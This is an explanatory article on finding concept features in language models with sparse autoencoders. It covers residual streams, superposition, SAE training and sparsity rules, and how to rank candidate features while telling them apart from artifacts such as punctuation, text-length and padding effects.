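# Finding the features for a concept inside a language model, and telling them from artifacts

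## What a layer holds, and what counts as a concept feature

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes the probability of each word or word fragment that could come next. In doing so, it produces many intermediate results, all of them lists of numbers. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a model's output by working out what those numbers stand for. One of its main tools since 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each list as a sum of a few parts from a large learned collection. Researchers call these parts features and search the collection for the ones that stand for a concept they care about, such as a bridge or a language.

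A search for a concept's features can turn up an artifact instead. Suppose someone collects passages about bridges and passages about other things, then ranks every feature by how much more strongly it responds to the bridge passages. The top feature could be one that responds to commas, because the bridge passages came from travel guides that happen to be full of them. Someone looking only at the ranking could not tell. Understanding how such a feature arises, and why it can outrank a real bridge feature, requires some knowledge of what a layer holds.

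### From text to activation vectors

A model first splits its input into tokens. Common words are single tokens, rarer words are split into several, and a comma is usually its own token. A token can even be smaller than a character, as in the small model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), where some Arabic letters take two tokens. After splitting the input, a model looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. *Representational Capacity* (Guha, 2026) gives typical sizes of 30,000 to 130,000 tokens for the vocabulary and 768 to 8,192 numbers per embedding.

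From there the lists pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the list at each token separately. Both parts take the current list as input and add their result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After ten layers it is simply a sum,

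h₁₀ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a₁₀ + m₁₀),

where h₀ is the embedding and a and m are what each layer's attention and MLP parts added. The list that a layer holds at one token position is an activation vector. It is useful to picture it as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions as the list has numbers.

Because attention moves information between positions, the vector at a token soon holds information about the context as well as the token itself. At "Bridge" in "the Golden Gate Bridge", it can hold which bridge is meant. At a comma later in the same sentence, it can hold both that the token is a comma and that the sentence is about a bridge. So a feature that is active on a comma may be responding to either, and the token alone doesn't show which.

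After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, which gives a score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to each score and dividing each result by their total. If only three tokens were possible and their scores were 3, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 84, 11 and 4 percent. Changing the vector at some layer can change these probabilities, and researchers use this to test whether a feature affects the model's output.

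### Why researchers gave up on reading single neurons

Reading a layer one number at a time makes some sense inside an MLP. The MLP multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer list, typically four times as long as the residual stream vector. It then applies a simple function to each entry separately (for example, replacing negative values with zero) and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the longer list are called neurons. Since the function acts on each neuron separately, a neuron is a natural candidate for a unit of meaning. The residual stream has no such units. Rotating its axes and adjusting the matrices around it to match would leave the model's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect its 17th number to mean anything in particular.

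In practice, neurons in language models were also hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model with 512 neurons and found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One of the researchers blindly scored neurons and SAE features for interpretability, sampling weak activations as well as strong ones. A score above 8 meant, roughly, that the unit was quite readable. The median feature scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0 because the scorer could not form a hypothesis about it. This was one annotator scoring 162 units in a very small model, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, cite newer work in which MLP neurons were more readable than this result suggests. But when SAEs became popular, the prevailing view was that neurons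 were hard to interpret, which explains why people looked for a different unit.

### Concepts as directions

Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further an activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A direction is a fixed set of proportions among the numbers in the vector. A neuron is the special case in which the direction runs along one axis.

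Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, point out that the hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that the vector is a sum of directions, each multiplied by the strength of its concept in the text. The second is that each concept has a probe, a second list of numbers, which a later layer can use to recover the concept's approximate strength by multiplying the probe and the vector entry by entry and adding up the products.

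The probe used to measure a concept need not equal the concept's direction. In a two-dimensional space, let "bridge" be the direction (1, 0) and "comma" be (0.6, 0.8). At a comma in a text that has nothing to do with bridges, the vector is (0.6, 0.8). Measuring "bridge" with its own direction gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, even though no bridge is present. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 0 for the comma and still gives 1 for a bridge. The vector keeps the two concepts distinguishable, so the error comes entirely from the choice of probe.

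Barez and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions is a useful approximation in some settings. In its favor, they note that simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations and that adding a single direction often changes a model's behavior in the expected way. They also list representations that do not fit, including concepts spread over several interacting subspaces. A method that assumes directions can therefore search for one that doesn't exist for a given concept.

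### More directions than dimensions

Two concepts in two dimensions can each have a perfect probe, but when there are more concepts than dimensions, they can't all have one. A model that writes about a wide range of subjects presumably needs far more concepts than the few thousand dimensions it has. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store all these concepts in directions that overlap slightly.

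Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that a network can store more properties of its input than it has dimensions. They trained a tiny network to store five properties in two dimensions. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, in opposite pairs. At 90 percent, it kept all five, arranged like the points of a pentagon.

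The pentagon also shows the drawback of this arrangement. Suppose its five arrows, 72 degrees apart, stand for commas, bridges, recipes, Korean text and dates, in that order. A text with only commas gives a reading of 1 for commas and 0.31 for bridges, an adjacent arrow. A threshold can remove the 0.31. But in a recipe full of commas, the bridge arrow lies between the two active ones and picks up 0.31 from each, for a reading of 0.62. Commas and recipes point partly against each other, so they read only 0.19 each. Bridges, which are absent from the text, now read about three times as high as the two concepts that are present. Researchers call this interference, and it is tolerable only if concepts that share space rarely occur together.

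Real models have many more dimensions. Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a classical bound to show that when directions far outnumber dimensions, the largest overlap cannot be much smaller than that. In 4,096 dimensions, this overlap is 1/64, or an angle of about 89 degrees. If 100 other concepts are active at full strength and their overlaps with "bridge" have random signs, they shift the bridge reading by about 0.16. If all 100 overlaps have the same sign, the shift is about 1.6, which is larger than the signal from a bridge of strength 1.

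Garg and colleagues calculate how many dimensions a layer needs to store m concepts and read each one linearly when at most k are active at once. A number proportional to k² × log m is enough, and nearly that many are necessary. Doubling the number of stored concepts therefore adds only a fixed number of dimensions, while doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the requirement. A layer can store a very large number of concepts as long as any one text uses few of them, and sparse autoencoders also rely on each text using few concepts.

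None of this proves that large models use superposition. Liu and colleagues examined four families of open models and found strong superposition in how they represent tokens, with more than fifty thousand tokens sharing at most a few thousand dimensions. Guha measured token embeddings in dozens of open models. In many, the embeddings are nearly at right angles to each other, but in another group, mostly models with smaller embedding dimensions, they are not. Both results are about tokens, so applying them to concepts requires a further assumption.

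Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for superposition than they seem, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example in which four contexts, A to D, are equally common, each calls for its own next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the average prediction error is about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the error falls to about 0.69. Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis, which seems right, and they note that methods like the SAE can find readable features whether or not it is true.

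### Concept, representation, feature, label

Researchers use "feature" loosely. Garg and colleagues use it for a property of the text that exists independently of any model, while Barez and colleagues use it for a structure in the model's activation space. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds the word applied to neurons, directions and parts of circuits, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. Much of the trouble in interpreting SAE results comes from conflating four things, so the terms need clear definitions.

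A concept, here, is a property of text that a person can name and judge present or absent. "This passage is about a bridge" is one, and judging it requires no model at all. (Some writers also count properties that a model tracks and no human has a word for. Those may well exist, but nobody can set out to search for them by name.)

The model's own representation of a concept is whatever in its activations carries the information and affects the output. It could be one direction, several directions across different layers, or something curved. The model could also lack such a representation if the distinction never helped it predict text. Researchers never observe this representation directly. For example, Barez and colleagues note that finding a direction that makes a model refuse more or less often does not show that it is the only or complete way the model represents refusal.

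A feature is one learned unit of an SAE, with a direction and an activation on every token. It comes from training the SAE, and researchers hope it corresponds to something the model represents.

A feature gets its label, such as "bridges", afterwards. The labeler is usually another language model, because SAEs have far too many features for people to label by hand. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the basic procedure in *Position*. The labeling model is shown texts on which the feature is strongly active and texts on which it is not, and is asked what the active ones share. To score the answer, a model marks which texts in a sample contain the proposed concept, and the marks are checked against the feature's activations. With the travel guides, this procedure can produce the wrong label, because the active texts share both a subject and a punctuation habit, and "bridges" is the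 more natural answer. The wrong label may also score well if the scoring sample comes from the same collection. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) concludes more generally that being able to give a feature a descriptive label does not show that the label captures what the feature does in the model.

A concept feature is one whose activation follows a concept across wordings and contexts. In the best-known example, from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with about 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature's strongest activations were essentially all on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, and it also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out that a feature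 for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also respond whenever the Golden Gate Bridge comes up. The strongest activations rule out both, because they occur essentially only for this bridge. Beckmann and Queloz add that even if a feature correlates perfectly with the bridge, the model may not use it to represent the bridge, and that showing it does takes a separate test of the feature's effect on the output.

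### Two ways to get an artifact

An artifact is anything, other than the concept itself, that makes a feature look like a concept feature. Artifacts come from the texts or from the SAE.

The comma feature, as described so far, may track commas accurately, but commas and bridges occur together in that collection of texts, which makes the comparison misleading. Methods that don't use an SAE have the same problem. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that a direction computed from contrasting texts can pick up other factors that co-occur with the target concept in the data.

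Features can also come from the text alone rather than from anything the model learned. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers inside each of their model's weight matrices, which destroyed whatever it had learned, and trained an SAE on the result. They still got many features that each responded to a single token, including "file", "nature" and the full stop. A feature for a punctuation mark is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything. Most of the shuffled model's other features made no sense to the researchers, who took this as evidence that the richer features in the trained model reflect its learning.

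The SAE can also cause weak activations on unrelated text. Suppose the model has a bridge direction, and the SAE learns a feature whose direction is slightly tilted from it, as in the example where an ordinary comma scored 0.6. This feature responds strongly to bridges and weakly to commas everywhere. Bricken and colleagues suggest such a tilt as one reason their features fit their descriptions less well at low activations. Templeton and colleagues saw the same pattern in the larger model and could not say which of several possible causes was responsible. These included imperfect decomposition, interference inside the model, and slightly inaccurate labels. Some of the weak activity may have been legitimate, since the bridge feature also responded faintly to other San Francisco landmarks, which a model could reasonably treat as related.

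How to fix an artifact depends on what caused it. If a comma feature ranks first because the bridge passages came from comma-heavy travel guides, it should drop in the ranking once the researcher adds bridge passages with few commas and comma-heavy passages about other subjects. New passages can also reveal that a bridge feature's direction is tilted, but they can't correct it, because the tilt is in the SAE's learned weights. Correcting it requires changing how the SAE decomposes the layer.

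## How a sparse autoencoder decomposes a layer

To train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers choose one layer of the model, run a large amount of text through the model, and save the layer's activation vectors. They then adjust the SAE's weights until it can rebuild each vector from a few features. The SAE learns these features from the vectors alone, without the text they came from or a list of concepts to look for. The choices researchers make during this process affect which concepts a later search can find.

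### Choosing a layer

Before the first layer, the vector at a token is just the token's embedding, so an SAE trained there could only learn features of single tokens. After the last layer, the vector goes to the unembedding, and much of its content relates to which token comes next. For example, at "Gate" in "the Golden Gate", an early layer may represent little more than the word, a middle layer may represent the landmark, and a late layer may mostly represent the prediction that "Bridge" is next. A middle layer is therefore probably the best place to look for landmark features.

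Templeton and colleagues trained their Claude 3 Sonnet SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model because they expected abstract features there. The residual stream also has fewer dimensions than the MLP has neurons, so training takes less compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained on a layer five sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4 because they wanted one near the end that would contain many features without being specialized for predicting the next token.

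Some indirect evidence supports this picture of the early layers. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on every layer of the small model Qwen3-1.7B and checked how well the model still predicted text when they replaced a layer's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions. The model kept most of its performance when they did this in the first two layers, did much worse in the next few, and then gradually improved with depth. They suggest that the earliest layers hold simple local features, which are easy to reconstruct, and that the following layers mix them. This is a guess based on reconstruction scores, and they did not test it by reading the features layer by layer.

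Researchers can also train an SAE on what a layer's attention part or MLP part adds, rather than on the residual stream. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, notes that these outputs show what one component contributes. A feature found in the residual stream at layer 20 may instead reflect something layer 5 added. A model can also spread one concept over several layers, and an SAE on any one of them then gives an incomplete picture.

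### Collecting and scaling the vectors

The text usually resembles what the model was trained on. For chat models, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, took prompts from public chat datasets, had the models respond, and continued training their SAEs on the results. If each vector has 4,096 two-byte numbers, storing the vectors for a billion tokens takes about eight terabytes for one layer. Gao and colleagues used 40 billion tokens for their largest SAE.

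Researchers then shuffle the vectors, so that a batch mixes tokens from many documents. The SAE treats each vector as a separate example, and all it has of the context is what the model's attention has already moved into that vector. (*Chunk-level* SAEs, the subject of *Beyond Token Scale* (2026), work with longer stretches of text.)

The vectors also need rescaling, because their typical length can differ by orders of magnitude between layers. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes multiplying the whole dataset by one constant so that the average length is √n, where n is the number of entries in a vector (for 4,096 entries, the average length is 64). This lets researchers reuse the same training settings on different models. A few vectors remain extremely long after rescaling. Because the training error is squared, a vector 100 times longer than the others counts 10,000 times as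 much at the same relative error. The Qwen team at Alibaba therefore removed such outliers in *Qwen-Scope* (2026). In two of its models, they came mostly from the first token of each input.

### Encoding and decoding

For each feature, the SAE learns a direction dᵢ, a list of encoder weights eᵢ and a single number cᵢ, the bias. The encoder multiplies the vector x by the encoder weights entry by entry, adds up the products, and adds the bias. The ReLU function then replaces a negative result with zero:

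fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ).

This fᵢ is the feature's activation. The decoder multiplies every direction by its activation and adds them all up, together with a fixed vector b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

The encoder weights act as the feature's probe, so they need not equal its direction, as with bridges and commas earlier.

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce a loss, averaged over the vectors:

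loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + … + fₘ‖dₘ‖).

The term ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. The rest is the L1 penalty, which adds up the activations, each multiplied by the length of its direction. A larger λ gives the penalty more weight relative to the squared distance.

If the penalty left out the lengths ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could lower it without using fewer features. Halving a feature's activation and doubling the length of its direction would leave the rebuilt vector unchanged but halve the feature's share of the penalty. Repeating this would bring the penalty close to zero. Including the length prevents this, because the product of activation and length stays the same. Bricken and colleagues prevented it in 2023 by fixing the length of every direction at 1. In 2024, Anthropic's team replaced that constraint with the weighted penalty,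 which it considered the most important change to its training since the 2023 work.

The L1 penalty determines which of two equally accurate decompositions has the lower loss. Suppose a dictionary has three directions of length 1, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8), and the vector is (1.2, 1.6). A coefficient of 2 on C rebuilds the vector, and so do coefficients of 1.2 on A and 1.6 on B. The reconstruction error is zero either way, but the L1 penalty is 2 for C alone and 1.2 + 1.6 = 2.8 for A and B together, so the loss is lower with C.

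The encoder has to produce that answer in one step. If each feature's encoder weights equaled its direction and the biases were zero, all three features would be on, with activations of 1.2, 1.6 and 2, and the rebuilt vector would be (2.4, 3.2), twice too long. Training has to find weights and biases that keep A and B off when C is enough, and do the same for thousands of overlapping features across billions of different vectors. It doesn't fully succeed, and Lamsiyah and colleagues note that an encoder shared across all inputs can do worse than a separate search for the best activations on each input.

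By default in 2024, Anthropic trained for 200,000 steps on batches of 2,048 or 4,096 vectors, up to about 800 million vectors in total. It raised λ from zero to its final value over the first 5 percent of the steps.

### Shrinkage

The L1 penalty is there to reduce the number of active features, but it also makes the remaining activations too small. In the example, let C be the only active feature, with activation a. The rebuilt vector then misses by 2 − a, so with a penalty of λ = 0.4 the loss is

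(2 − a)² + 0.4a.

At a = 2, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0.80. The penalty moves the minimum to a = 1.8, where the reconstruction is slightly wrong but the loss is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76.

The activation falls by λ/2 = 0.2 whatever its correct value was, so the proportional loss is greatest when a concept is only weakly present. An activation of 2 loses a tenth of its value, an activation of 0.4 loses half, and any activation below 0.2 becomes zero.

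Gao and colleagues measured shrinkage in trained SAEs. They kept the directions and the choice of active features fixed and searched for the activations that best reconstructed each vector. In SAEs trained with the L1 penalty, these activations were higher on average than the encoder's. Using them reduced the error but closed only part of the gap to SAEs trained without the penalty, so shrinkage was not the only problem.

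### Other sparsity rules

Penalizing the number of active features, instead of the sum of their activations, is difficult because training makes small changes to the weights, and a small change usually leaves that number the same. The penalty then gives no information about which way to change the weights. The designs that have largely replaced the L1 penalty avoid this problem in different ways.

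A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations at each token and sets the others to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so training only minimizes the reconstruction error and avoids the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. Researchers can also set the number of active features directly, instead of adjusting λ until the number is roughly right. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a drawback, which is that every token gets exactly k features. With k = 50, a comma gets as many features as a technical term, though it probably needs fewer.

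BatchTopK relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch. For a batch of 4,096 tokens and k = 50, it keeps the 204,800 largest activations, so one token might have 20 active features and another 120. This makes a token's features depend on the other tokens in the batch, so after training, researchers replace the rule with fixed thresholds that give about the same result.

JumpReLU SAEs have a threshold for each feature from the start, and training sets its value. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced them to solve a problem that the three directions above can illustrate. Suppose C's encoder weights equal its direction. On the vector (0, 1.6), C's activation is 1.28, even though B alone can rebuild the vector. Lowering C's bias by 1.28 turns it off there, but also reduces its activation on (1.2, 1.6) from 2 to 0.72. A threshold of 1.5 instead sets the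 1.28 to zero and leaves the 2 unchanged. To train the thresholds, the researchers estimate how moving each one would affect the average loss, using the tokens on which the feature's value before thresholding is close to the threshold. This lets them penalize the number of active features directly.

On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs rebuilt the vectors at least as accurately as TopK SAEs with the same number of active features, and often slightly more so. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK but has mixed results against JumpReLU. These differences are small, so for someone looking for a concept, choosing among the three probably matters less than moving away from L1. All three cut off small activations, which may remove some of the weak responses to unrelated text that a tilted direction causes. Templeton and colleagues found that setting small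 activations to zero could make features more specific without adding much reconstruction error.

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, reconstruct a layer's activations from nested sets of features (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025). The features have a fixed order, and the loss adds up the errors of several reconstructions, for example one from the first 2,000 features, one from the first 8,000, and one from all 32,000. The early features must therefore reconstruct the activations reasonably well without the later ones.

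This nesting discourages a fault known as absorption, in which a general feature stays off in some cases that it should cover. Suppose an ordinary SAE has one feature for landmarks and another for the Golden Gate Bridge. It can use one fewer active feature by building "landmark" into the bridge feature's direction and leaving the landmark feature off whenever this bridge comes up. In a Matryoshka SAE, the landmark feature may be among the first 2,000 and the bridge feature not. Those 2,000 still have to reconstruct the layer's activations on texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, so training favors turning the landmark feature on. Researchers can add nesting to either kind of sparsity rule. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025) combines it with BatchTopK, and McDougall and colleagues combine it with JumpReLU. *Attribution-Guided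 Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) credits it with strong results on tests such as removing a chosen concept, but warns that it doesn't make the same features return in every training run.

### Width, L0, explained variance and dead features

Dictionary width is the number of features in the SAE, and L0 is the average number active on a token. L0 is much smaller than the width. In the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary, fewer than 300 of about 34 million features were active on a token on average, or less than one in 100,000.

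A lower L0 gives a shorter description of each token but a larger error. In 2024, Anthropic reported figures for SAEs with 131,072 features on the residual stream of a four-layer model. Raising λ from 2 to 5 to 10 lowered L0 from 82 to 33 to 9 and raised the normalized error from 0.10 to 0.16 to 0.25. Nobody knows the right L0 for a given layer, and it affects which concepts turn up. Gao and colleagues tested how well the best single feature in an SAE could predict the answers in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, on matters such as sentiment and language. In the small model GPT-2, the scores improved as L0 rose and then got worse. A higher L0 also made it harder to use simple patterns of tokens to explain when features were active.

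Explained variance is the share of the variation in the vectors that the SAE captures. The baseline is to guess the average vector every time. If the baseline's mean squared error is 100 and the SAE's is 35, the SAE explains 65 percent of the variance. A concept that shows up only in the remaining 35 percent has no feature in the SAE.

Explained variance counts all variation equally, whether or not the model uses it. Researchers therefore also feed the rebuilt vectors back into the model and measure how much worse its predictions become. In tests by He and colleagues, raising L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed the explained variance but generally improved the predictions. How good such a result looks depends heavily on the scale used to report it. When Gao and colleagues put the output of their 16-million-feature SAE into GPT-4, its predictions became about as good as those of a model trained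 with a tenth of the computing power. The same SAE scored 98.2 percent on an older scale, where zero means wiping out the whole layer, but wiping out a layer is so destructive that nearly any reconstruction scores well on that scale.

Dead features essentially never activate, and the usual test is no activation over 10 million tokens. A feature that is off contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so training a plain SAE provides no signal for improving it, and it tends to stay off. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 percent of features die when they did nothing to prevent it. They reduced this to 7 percent in their largest SAE by starting each feature's encoder weights parallel to its direction and adding a loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones missed. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) instead describes a small penalty on features for staying off, along with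 starting biases that make every feature active on some tokens.

Dead features are never active, so they don't produce false matches in a search, but they make a dictionary's width misleading. If two dictionaries have the same width but half the features in one are dead, that one has only half as many features that could represent the concept.

### Dictionaries in use

The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of 2024 showed that the method worked on a large commercial model. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, using the L1 penalty with λ = 5. All three explained at least 65 percent of the variance. About 2 percent of the features were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 percent in the middle and 65 percent in the largest, which left the largest with roughly 12 million working features. Neither the model nor its vectors were public, so outsiders could not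 train their own SAEs on it.

Most researchers now start from an open release instead. The largest is Gemma Scope 2, for Google's Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind (2025) published it in December 2025 after storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion SAE parameters. It includes SAEs for every layer, with a wider range of sizes at four depths, from 25 to 85 percent of the way through each model. Its sparsity penalty grows with the square of the distance from a target L0, so training settles near that target, and a second penalty discourages features from being active too often. *Qwen-Scope* followed in May 2026. Its SAEs cover seven of Alibaba's Qwen models and have almost no dead features. A month later, He and colleagues described a set of SAEs for the chat versions of three Qwen3 models and promised to release the weights.

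| SAEs | Language model | Layers | Width | L0 | Sparsity rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | Middle | 1M, 4M, 34M | Under 300 | L1 penalty |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | All | 16k to 1M | 10 to 150 | JumpReLU, Matryoshka |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, 1.7B to 35B | All | 32k to 128k | 50 or 100 | TopK |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | All | 16k, 65k | 80 or 160 | JumpReLU |

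An L0 of about 100 has become a common default. For example, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the standard SAEs from the first Gemma Scope release, which have an L0 close to 100. Individual researchers add SAEs for newer models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, lists sets for OpenAI's gpt-oss, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.3 70B, among others. One of the more recent SAEs, from Chanin's *Gemma 4 SAEs*, is a Matryoshka SAE with 131,000 features for layer 30 of Gemma 4 31B.

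Someone who finds a bridge feature in one dictionary can look for it in others trained on the same layer with different widths and L0 values. If it appears at only one setting, it may be an artifact of that setting.

### What training does not reward

The loss falls when the SAE rebuilds vectors more accurately or with less activity. It doesn't measure whether features match human concepts, so training favors features that lower the loss whether or not a person could name them.

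The three directions from earlier show how this can go wrong. Suppose the model represents bridges along A and travel writing along B, as separate concepts. If bridges in the training text appear mostly in travel guides, vectors like (1.2, 1.6) will be common. The SAE can then lower its loss by learning C, "bridge in a travel guide", because the penalty is 2 for C and 2.8 for A and B together. Learning C also helps a TopK SAE, because C takes up one of the k places instead of two. A search for bridges would find C and might miss bridges in engineering reports, even though the model represents the two concepts separately. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs have learned such combinations in toy models, and they list whether this also happens in real models as an open problem.

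Good reconstruction does not rule this out. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case, an infinitely wide dictionary with one active feature per token. It could assign a separate direction to every possible vector and reconstruct them all perfectly, yet reveal nothing about their structure. Less extreme cases can be tested on artificial data, where the correct directions are known. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment with 128 such directions, in which TopK SAEs recovered 98.4 percent of them with k = 20 active features but only 23.4 percent with k = 50. Allowing more active features generally makes reconstruction easier, so a low error at k = 50 would not have shown that most of the directions were wrong.

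Still, the loss seems to be a useful proxy. Templeton and colleagues found that dictionaries with a low loss tended to have interpretable features. In GPT-4, the best single features got better at the 61 classification tasks as the SAE trained, although it had no access to the answers. If a model represents each text with a few concepts out of many, an SAE trained to use few features at a time should find some of them. But small improvements in the loss may not make features more interpretable. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people and a language model rate randomly chosen features, and those from JumpReLU SAEs were about as interpretable as those from designs with worse reconstruction. McDougall and colleagues say there is still no agreed measure of an SAE's quality. As one check, researchers compare trained SAEs with ones whose parts remain random.

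When no feature matches a concept, the model may lack the concept, but Lamsiyah and colleagues list other possible explanations. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, the sparsity rule may have favored another decomposition, the training text may have contained too few examples, or the encoder may have missed activations that a slower search would have found. Trying another layer or dictionary can help tell these explanations apart, and with the open releases it usually requires no new training.

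## Ranking features for a chosen concept

A dictionary with 65,000 features is too large to read through, so someone looking for a bridge feature needs a way to rank the most promising ones first. Most methods compare how strongly each feature responds to different texts. A feature that ranks high is only a candidate feature and needs further testing.

### Searching with one prompt

The simplest method is to run the model on a short text about the concept and list the features that are most active at a relevant token. Templeton and colleagues did this with "The Golden Gate Bridge" in their 34-million-feature dictionary. At the token "Bridge", the five strongest features responded to:

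1. the Golden Gate Bridge
2. the word "bridge" in several languages
3. words in phrases involving "Golden Gate"
4. the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, in several languages
5. names of landmarks, such as Machu Picchu and Times Square

All five features fit the token, which has many properties at once, so a single prompt can't distinguish them. Someone looking for a feature for bridges in general might pick the second, but this prompt doesn't show whether that feature would respond to a description of a bridge that never uses the word.

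Other prompts give worse results. Templeton and colleagues warn that the top features often relate to syntax, punctuation, specific words or other details of the prompt. In one test, John says he wants to be alone and the model has to complete a sentence about how he feels. Several of the features with the highest average activation responded to the special token at the start of the text. The next three responded to a need to be alone, to "be" in phrases like "want to be", and to the word "alone". A sadness feature that contributed to the answer "sad" was not among them. In another test, the model had to work out that Kobe Bryant played in California, and the California feature ranked only 97th by activation. The researchers found it by estimating each feature's effect on the output, which activations alone generally do not determine, as Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder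 Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*

Ranking features by activation is unreliable partly because features have different scales. One feature may typically reach 9 when active and another only 4, so the first tends to rank higher whatever the text is about.

### Adding positive and negative prompts

Templeton and colleagues' remedy was to use several prompts about the concept and keep only the features active on all of them. Sometimes they had Claude write varied prompts on a topic. They often also removed features active on "negative" prompts, which didn't involve the concept. Negative prompts mattered most for images, because some features were strongly active on many pictures regardless of content. After the researchers removed features active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top feature for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge was the bridge feature. The next three were two features for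 San Francisco and one for landmarks and nature trails.

Even a few prompts can rule out most irrelevant features. Suppose a feature has nothing to do with bridges and is active on a random half of all prompts. The chance that it is active on five positive prompts and inactive on five negative ones is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. But if the dictionary has 2,000 such features, about two will still pass this test by chance.

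The filter can also remove the right feature, because a single prompt can disqualify it. The Golden Gate Bridge feature responds faintly to other San Francisco landmarks, so a negative prompt about one of them could eliminate it. A general landmark feature could fail to activate on a positive prompt because of absorption. Scoring features over many texts reduces this risk, since a feature can fail on a few of them and still rank high.

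### From tokens to one number per text

A contrast set is a collection of texts with the concept, paired with texts without it. To rank features over a contrast set, researchers usually need one number for each feature on each text, but a feature has a separate activation on every token. Combining these activations into one number is called pooling.

The two common ways to score a feature on a text are to take its maximum or its mean activation over the tokens. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum, which depends less on the text's length and on how often a word is repeated. The mean favors features that are active on many tokens. In a text of 64 tokens, a bridge feature with an activation of 6 on one token would have a mean of 0.09, while a comma feature with an activation of 9 on six tokens would have a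 mean of 0.84. The mean can still work when the whole text is about the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest mean activation of all features on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article, in each of the languages that Templeton and colleagues tested.

The maximum still depends partly on text length, because a longer text gives a feature more chances to activate. A feature that is active on a random 1 percent of tokens activates at least once in 47 percent of 64-token texts, but in more than 99 percent of 512-token texts. If the bridge passages are longer than the others, thousands of irrelevant features will seem to respond more to bridges. Ma and colleagues therefore cut all texts to 64 tokens. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length. When they mixed the groups, differences between them typically accounted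 for most of the measured relation between a feature and the output.

Padding causes a similar error. Software that processes several texts together usually fills up the shorter ones with padding tokens, and the model computes vectors at those positions too. Unless the researcher excludes these positions, a feature that responds to padding will separate short texts from long ones. Including them also lowers the mean of a feature that is zero on padding. For a 20-token text padded to 64 tokens, that mean falls to less than a third of its correct value.

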